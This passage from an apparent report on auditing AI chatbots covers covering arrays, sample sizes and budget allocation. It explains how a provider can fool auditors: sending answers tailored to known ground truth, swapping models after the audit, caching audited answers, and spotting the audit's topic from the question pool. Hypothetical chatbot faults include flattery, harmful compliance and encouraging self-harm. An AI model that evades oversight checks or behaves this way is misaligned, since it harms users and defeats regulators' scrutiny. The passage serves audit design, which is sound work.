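Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, prove that checking a provider's answers against known correct ones fails if the provider knows which correct answers the auditor has. The auditor will accept any set of answers that is fair and accurate enough. At least one such set must exist, since otherwise the auditor could fail the provider without asking anything. A provider that knows the standard can find such a set and send it. Public test sets are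 therefore a poor basis for an audit, even though they are easy to check.

Keeping the correct answers private helps, but only to a limited extent. In experiments with US census records and photographs of celebrities, a dishonest provider could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups. The researchers then set a limit on errors, based on the best accuracy that honest models had achieved, and increased the audit from 100 examples to 5,000. The gap that a provider could hide shrank to zero in one of the four cases they plotted, which involved recognising whether somebody was smiling. In the other three, a provider could still hide some of the gap however large the audit was.

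Smiles are easy to recognise, so honest systems make few mistakes and false answers stand out. On harder tasks, honest systems make many mistakes, so a provider can pass off false answers as honest errors. Many chatbot questions are closer to these harder tasks. For example, experts often disagree about the best reply to someone in distress, which would make it easy for a dishonest provider to disguise deliberately bad replies.

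### Why flexible models are harder to audit

A provider may also answer every audit question honestly and then change the system. The auditor can repeat the questions later, so the new system has to give the same answers to them. In *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) studied how much a system could change while still giving those answers.

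How much an auditor can learn from a few answers depends on how flexible the model is. A very simple model that decides on loans by income alone has a single cut-off, so a few answers near it reveal how the model treats everyone else. But if a model can fit any pattern of answers, its answer about one person places no limit on its answer about another. For such models, choosing questions at random has been proved to protect an auditor at least as well as any other method.

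The gap between two groups' approval rates can be anywhere from −1 to 1, a range of 2. If the auditor has asked about a share *a* of all the possible people in each group, the provider can still choose the remaining answers freely, which leaves a range of

2 − 2*a*.

After an audit of 10% of each group, the gap could still vary over a range of 1.8. Random sampling is still a good way to measure the system as it was on the day of the audit, but the results may not hold for the system that replaces it.

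Experiments with four kinds of model on three small datasets fitted the theory. On two of the datasets, the most flexible models, which combine many decision trees, came close to the worst case. Simple models were much harder to manipulate when the dataset was large. On the third dataset, which covered reoffending, none of the models was very flexible and the effect was weaker.

A hosted chatbot gives its provider at least as much freedom to treat testers differently, though nobody in that study tested a language model. Without retraining anything, the provider could store the old answers to the audited questions and return them whenever somebody asked again, much as America.gov reuses answers for up to two hours. Rewording the questions would get around a simple store like this, so a returning auditor should not use exactly the same words.

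### From yes/no answers to conversations

These results all concern systems that answer yes or no. Godinot and colleagues expect oblivious audits to extend to other measures, provided that changing one answer shifts the overall result by at most a known amount. A measure of a chatbot's replies can meet that condition if a judge labels each reply, for instance as a refusal or not. A regulator could then ask 200 questions in English and 200 in French and compare the refusal rates. Changing two replies would again be enough to hide a one-point gap.

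Control questions are harder to use with chatbots, because an honest chatbot may answer the same question differently the next time. Suppose its replies get a different mark 5% of the time when the auditor repeats a question. With 50 control questions, an honest provider would have a 92% chance of at least one mismatch. The auditor therefore couldn't treat a single mismatch as proof of cheating, and would have to ask each control question several times and compare the rates. Ordinary variation would then hide two changed replies in 400.

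An auditor could still notice a completely different version. The version in the audit might refuse 95% of dangerous requests, while the one ordinary accounts received refused 70%. With 50 control questions, the auditor would then expect about 47 or 48 refusals in the audit and 35 from the ordinary accounts, a difference very unlikely to arise by chance. For chatbots, control questions are therefore of little use for detecting a few doctored replies, but they can expose a special configuration.

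An audit that compares the auditor's answers with those given to ordinary accounts works only if those accounts have the same configuration as the one audited. An account in an A/B test might get different answers for an innocent reason. The provider would have to declare which configuration it used for the audit, and the auditor would need control answers from accounts that were supposed to have the same one.

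Long conversations are a bigger obstacle for an oblivious audit, because it needs all its questions in advance. A tester trying to get dangerous information from a chatbot chooses each message in response to the last reply. Both the GAO's investigators and the Canadian researchers worked that way. Such an audit could cover single questions and scripted conversations, but would miss failures that appear only when somebody persists.

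The provider could also tell from the pool what the audit was about. If the pool held 2,000 questions about elections, the provider could have staff check every reply, which would cost little compared with the risk of failing the audit. The auditor could mix in thousands of unrelated questions, but a provider worried about its election answers would still know which replies to check.

For a chatbot, the auditor might do better to sample from real traffic. The provider would commit to every reply as it went out and learn only later which ones the auditor had picked, as in the scheme for proving a random sample of replies. The auditor could then name its choices openly, without private retrieval. It would need users' consent or a way to remove personal details, and some accounts of its own to check that the committed replies matched what users received.

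## Whether a very large set of configurations can be tested

Sampling real traffic mostly shows an auditor the versions that most users get. With the provider's complete list of settings, an auditor could also select the less common versions, but the modest product described earlier had 409,600 configurations. Supporters of limited disclosure doubt that anyone could use such a list. Software engineers have faced the same problem for decades, and they test a few configurations chosen so that each option for one setting appears at least once with each option for every other setting.

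### Six tests for ten flags

Two on/off flags have four combinations: both on, both off, only the first on, or only the second on. Ten flags form 45 pairs, which makes 180 combinations to check. Each test sets all ten flags, so it covers 45 of these combinations, one for each pair. *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* (Serra, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule for building the smallest set of tests that covers all 180. That set has six tests, while testing every combination of the ten flags would take 1,024.

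| Test | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | on | on | on | on | on | on | on | on | on | on |
| 2 | on | on | on | on | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| 3 | on | – | – | – | on | on | on | – | – | – |
| 4 | – | on | – | – | on | – | – | on | on | – |
| 5 | – | – | on | – | – | on | – | on | – | on |
| 6 | – | – | – | on | – | – | on | – | on | on |

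Flags A and J, for example, are both on in test 1 and both off in test 4, while only A is on in test 2 and only J is on in test 5. The six tests also cover all four combinations for every other pair. Each flag is on in test 1 and in two additional tests. No two flags have the same two additional tests, so each is on at least once while the other is off. Between them, two flags are on in at most five of the six tests, so both are off in at least one.

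A set of tests like this is called a *covering array*. If a filter failed only when A was off and J was on, tests 5 and 6 would both reveal the failure. The auditor could then change one flag at a time to find the two responsible.

The array grows slowly as the provider adds flags. An eleventh flag doubles the number of combinations but adds only one test to the array. The array grows faster when the auditor covers triples or larger groups, or when settings have more than two values. The figures below for ten flags come from *A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays* (Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues, 2011). The others come from *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and are for an Android phone app with nine settings of three to five values each.

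| Groups of settings covered | Tests for ten on/off flags (1,024 combinations) | Tests for the phone app (172,800 combinations) |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 6 | 29 |
| Triples | 12 | 137 |
| Fours | 24 | 625 |
| Fives | 48 to 56 | 2,532 |
| Sixes | 96 to 116 | 9,168 |

With *n* settings of *v* values each, the number of tests needed to cover every combination of values in every group of *t* settings grows roughly in proportion to *v*^*t* × log *n*. The number therefore rises slowly as settings are added but quickly as each setting gains more values. Covering every group of three takes 12 tests for ten on/off settings, but Kuhn and colleagues needed 151 for ten settings with four values each.

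For the product with 409,600 configurations, 100 tests are enough to cover every pair of setting values. Fewer would not be enough, because each of the 20 regions has to appear with each of the five personas. If the provider's list showed that the 20 regions shared only three sets of rules, about 20 tests would be enough. Covering every triple would take at least 400 tests if all 20 regions were treated separately.

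Some combinations cannot occur, such as a teenager's account on a business plan. The auditor can't delete the tests that contain them, because each test also covers other pairs that may appear nowhere else. Software for building arrays can avoid these combinations, but finding the smallest array then becomes much harder.

Covering arrays also don't have to be predictable. Serra and colleagues point out that swapping two columns, or exchanging on and off throughout a column, produces another valid array. For ten flags, this gives more than five million different sets of six configurations. The auditor can pick one of these sets at random, so the provider can't prepare special versions for the six configurations in advance.

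The same counting can show how little an existing audit covered. *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*, by Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, describes how to calculate the share of combinations that any set of tests includes. An audit of a single configuration of ten on/off flags covers a quarter of the possible pairs of flag values and an eighth of the triples.

### How many settings it takes to cause a fault

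Testing every pair of setting values would help little if most faults appeared only when eight settings had particular values. NIST began studying this in 1999 by counting how many conditions had to be true at once to trigger each known failure. Kuhn and colleagues collected the results for six kinds of software.

| Software | Failures triggered by one condition | By two or fewer | By three or fewer | By four or fewer |
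|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66% | 97% | 99% | 100% |
| NASA scientific database | 68% | 93% | 98% | 100% |
| Web browser | 29% | 76% | 95% | 97% |
| Web server | 42% | 70% | 89% | 96% |
| Network security | 17% | 62% | 87% | 98% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (planted faults) | Not reported | 53% | 74% | 89% |

No observed failure needed more than six conditions, so NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* describes covering every group of four to six conditions as "effectively exhaustive", while accepting that this cannot guarantee finding every defect. Kuhn and colleagues warn that covering only pairs may miss 10% to 40% of faults, or more.

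The conditions behind these percentages include inputs as well as settings. One of NIST's examples of a two-condition fault requires an altitude of zero and a volume below 2.2, and neither is a setting. The studies also cover only failures that somebody noticed. A fault that needs nine conditions would rarely cause a failure, so it could stay out of the statistics for years.

Research limited to configuration faults gives similar figures. In *Variability Bugs in Highly-Configurable Systems*, Abal, Melo and colleagues (2017) studied 98 bugs in the Linux operating system and three smaller programs, all of which appear in some configurations and not others. Of these bugs, 41 depended on one feature, 35 on two, 17 on three, and the remaining 5 on four or five. Tests covering every pair of features would therefore reach 76 of the bugs, and tests covering every triple would reach 93. The researchers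 chose the bugs for variety, so these shares may not hold for all bugs. Half of the bugs appeared only when at least one feature was off, so testing with every feature on would have missed them.

Occasionally a fault needs a particular combination of settings. *Configuration-dependent Fault Localization* (2019) describes a Linux bug that appears only with four options on and a fifth off. A configuration chosen at random has a 1 in 32 chance of matching all five, so a small array that covers only pairs of options could easily miss the bug.

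*A Comparison of 10 Sampling Algorithms for Configurable Systems* (Medeiros, Kästner and colleagues, 2016) compared ways of choosing which configurations to test, using 135 known faults in 24 open-source programs. Testing two configurations of each file, one with as many options on as possible and one with as many off as possible, found almost 80% of the faults. Covering every pair of options found more than 92%, and covering every group of five found them all. Random choice found 92% on average with fewer than three configurations per file. Combining pair coverage with tests that switched off one option at a time found 97%.

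These results came from favourable conditions, because Medeiros and colleagues worked on one file at a time and at first ignored rules about which options could be combined. When they added the 293,826 such rules in Linux, their software ran out of memory trying to cover triples, even with 120 gigabytes. A chatbot with a few dozen settings is far smaller than Linux, so memory should not be an obstacle for most AI audits.

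The researchers counted a fault as found if the method selected a configuration that contained it, assuming that whoever tested that configuration would notice. This assumption is reasonable for a program that crashes, but a chatbot with a bad setting may give bad answers only slightly more often, which a tester could miss.

### Measuring a rate instead of waiting for a crash

Suppose a chatbot gives in to 35% of a set of harmful requests in its standard version, and a flag raises the figure to 40%. To detect the change, the auditor has to test both versions many times. The number of conversations needed for each is

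*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change. With rates of 0.35 and 0.40,

*n* = 7.85 × (0.2275 + 0.24) / 0.0025 ≈ 1,470,

or roughly 1,500 conversations per configuration. Detecting a rise from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000 would take about 235,000.

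The Canadian audit of chatbots cost about ten cents per attack in API fees. At that price, testing one configuration with 1,500 conversations would cost $150. Testing all 409,600 configurations would cost about $61 million, while testing the 100 in the pairwise array would cost $15,000. An app's cap of 150 questions every three hours would be a tighter limit, because one account would need 125 days to ask the 150,000 questions for the pairwise array.

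Even $15,000 is too low an estimate. With 100 comparisons, the auditor needs a stricter threshold to avoid false alarms, which raises the number of conversations per configuration to about 3,500. The conversations also need to differ, because asking one question 1,500 times only measures the response to that question.

Auditors can run fewer conversations by using each one to study several flags. A 12-test array for ten flags can cover every triple and also be balanced. Each flag is on in six tests and off in six, and each pair of flags has each of its four combinations three times. To measure one flag's effect, the auditor compares the six tests with it on against the six with it off. The effects of the other nine flags largely cancel out. With 250 conversations per test, each side of the comparison has 1,500, so 3,000 conversations would be enough to look for a five-point effect from any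 of the ten flags. Testing the standard version and then each flag separately would take 16,500.

This saving depends on the flags' effects being roughly additive. If two flags are harmful only together, some of their joint effect can show up in the estimates for other flags. The six-test array cannot separate the effects of ten flags, because it has fewer tests than flags. Auditors can use it to find a filter that fails completely, but it is little help in explaining a small change in a rate.

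Researchers already use balanced designs for AI software. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) describes an experiment on four optional components of a coding assistant. The core of the experiment used eight of the 16 possible combinations, chosen so that joint effects of two components could not distort the estimated effect of any single component.

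Fixed limits require far fewer tests, because each result is again pass or fail. If a provider promises that a filter blocks a published phrase in every version, an auditor can cover every pair of listed settings by trying the phrase once in each of the 100 configurations.

### Instructions that change each other's effects

In ordinary software, settings usually affect each other only where somebody has written code that depends on both. Kuhn and colleagues used data on 7,685 decision points in aircraft software, of which about 74% depended on one variable and 94% on two or fewer. A model processes all the instructions in its system prompt together instead of at separate decision points, so any line could alter the effect of any other, and nobody knows a limit on how many can combine.

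*Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) sets out a way to measure these combined effects. It tests instructions about format, persona and urgency, with three options for each, in all 27 combinations. The interaction is the difference between the actual result and the one predicted by adding up the separate effects:

*I* = *Y*(actual) − (*Y*(baseline) + Δ(format) + Δ(persona) + Δ(urgency)).

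Suppose a chatbot refuses 95% of dangerous requests, and the format, persona and urgency instructions lower that rate by one, two and one percentage points when each is used alone. Adding these effects predicts a refusal rate of 91% when all three are used together. If the measured rate is 75%, the interaction is −16 points. We can't tell from this figure whether all three instructions were necessary, since two of them could be responsible for the whole drop.

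Evidence is mixed on how common such interactions are. *More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tested all 32 combinations of five components of an AI agent: planning, tools, memory, step-by-step reasoning and self-checking. For a small Llama model answering factual questions, adding up the components' separate effects accounted for 92% of the variation in scores. This simple formula also predicted the scores of combinations left out of the calculation better than one that included interactions between pairs of components.

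That is encouraging for auditors, but tools alone accounted for 70% of the components' total effect, so a simple model would fit fairly well whatever the other four did. In one comparison, adding self-checking to a tool-using agent lowered the small model's score by about seven points and raised a larger model's by about the same amount. Liu also found many components that hurt in one combination and helped in another. Some of these reversals may be due to chance, because most configurations were tested on only 100 questions, which left a margin of error of about ten points either way on a maths test. The study measured correct answers, so it does not show whether safety settings interact in the same way.

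Other researchers have tested only a sample of the combinations. *TCARD* (2026) studies 15 optional prompt components, used three at a time, which gives 455 possible prompts. The experiment tested 21 of them on 200 maths problems each.

*Pimp My LLM* (Zine, Quinton and Rouvoy, 2026) reports the largest test of this kind. The researchers listed the settings that control how a popular open-source library generates text, including temperature, and found about 9.37 trillion valid configurations. They tested 254 of these. Two programs designed to cover pairs of settings selected 77 and 81, and the researchers added 96 at random. They ran each configuration ten times on three small models with 164 programming problems, for a total of about 1.25 million prompts.

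Using part of these results, they could predict the accuracy of the held-back configurations to within about one percentage point on average. Choosing configurations at random worked nearly as well as the better of the two pairwise programs, much as it did for Medeiros and colleagues. However, the held-back configurations came from the same 254, so the test provides little evidence about unusual combinations that none of the three methods would pick. The study measured energy use, speed and code correctness, but did not cover system prompts, personas or filters.

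*FairSense* (2025) uses covering arrays to choose settings for simulations of long-term fairness, and according to *TestifAI* (2026), work on deep learning has used them to vary a model's inputs. However, there appears to be no published study that applies a covering array or an adaptive search to the safety settings of a commercial chatbot, so auditors would have to establish for themselves how many settings it usually takes to make a chatbot unsafe. A first study would probably be cheap. At the Canadian audit's price per attack, a company could test all 1,024 combinations of ten flags on 100 requests each for about $10,000.

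### Spending a fixed budget

An auditor with a limited number of test conversations can allocate them according to how many users receive each version, using exposure logs, or how much harm each version could plausibly do. Suppose the auditor can run 12,000 conversations across three live versions. The standard version flatters the user in 35% of conversations. The second has a new line about tone and flatters the user in 40%. The third has a weaker filter and encourages self-harm in one conversation in 500, which the other two never do. The auditor knows how the settings differ but not how they affect behaviour.

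| Version | Share of users | Conversations, divided by users | Chance of finding the fault | Conversations, divided by harm | Chance of finding the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 80% | 9,600 | – | 500 | – |
| New line about tone | 18% | 2,160 | 99% | 500 | 37% |
| Weaker filter | 2% | 240 | 38% | 11,000 | Over 99.9% |

An auditor who allocates tests by number of users will almost certainly notice the extra flattery but probably miss the encouragement of self-harm. One who allocates them by plausible harm will find the encouragement of self-harm but probably miss the flattery. In a million conversations across all users, the line about tone would cause 9,000 additional flattering answers, and the weaker filter would cause about 40 that encouraged self-harm. Whoever commissions the audit should decide beforehand which matters more, because that choice cannot be made on statistical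 grounds.

With only three versions, giving each one 4,000 conversations is better than either alternative, because it would find both faults more than 99% of the time. But dividing the same 12,000 conversations equally among 100 configurations leaves 120 for each, which gives only about a 21% chance of finding a fault that occurs once in 500 conversations.

An *adaptive* audit starts with a few conversations in every configuration and runs the rest in those with the worst results. With 12,000 conversations and 100 configurations, the auditor could begin with 60 in each, continue with 150 in each of the worst 20, and finish with 1,500 in each of the worst two. The auditor should judge the last round separately from the earlier ones, because a configuration picked for its bad results may have produced them by chance.

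This method would easily pick out a version that complied with 60% of harmful requests when the others complied with 35%. It is much less reliable for small differences, and a version that complied with 40% would have only about an even chance of getting past the first round. It is worst at finding rare dangerous behaviour, since 60 conversations have only an 11% chance of including any behaviour that occurs once in 500.

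Software engineers can improve their chances of finding bugs by ranking configurations before running tests. *Feature-Interaction Aware Configuration Prioritization for Configurable Code* (2019) describes CoPro, a tool that scans source code for settings that could conflict. For example, one feature might remove the step that gives a variable its value, while another tries to use that variable. CoPro puts configurations with such conflicts first, and it found 17 bugs missing from the database that Abal and colleagues built.

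A similar scan of a chatbot's code could find a flag that skips a filter, but not a sentence in a prompt that weakens one. For prompts, auditors would have to rely on their own judgement and some random choices. An adaptive audit should therefore reserve part of its budget for any version with a missing or weakened filter, even if that version's first 60 conversations go well.
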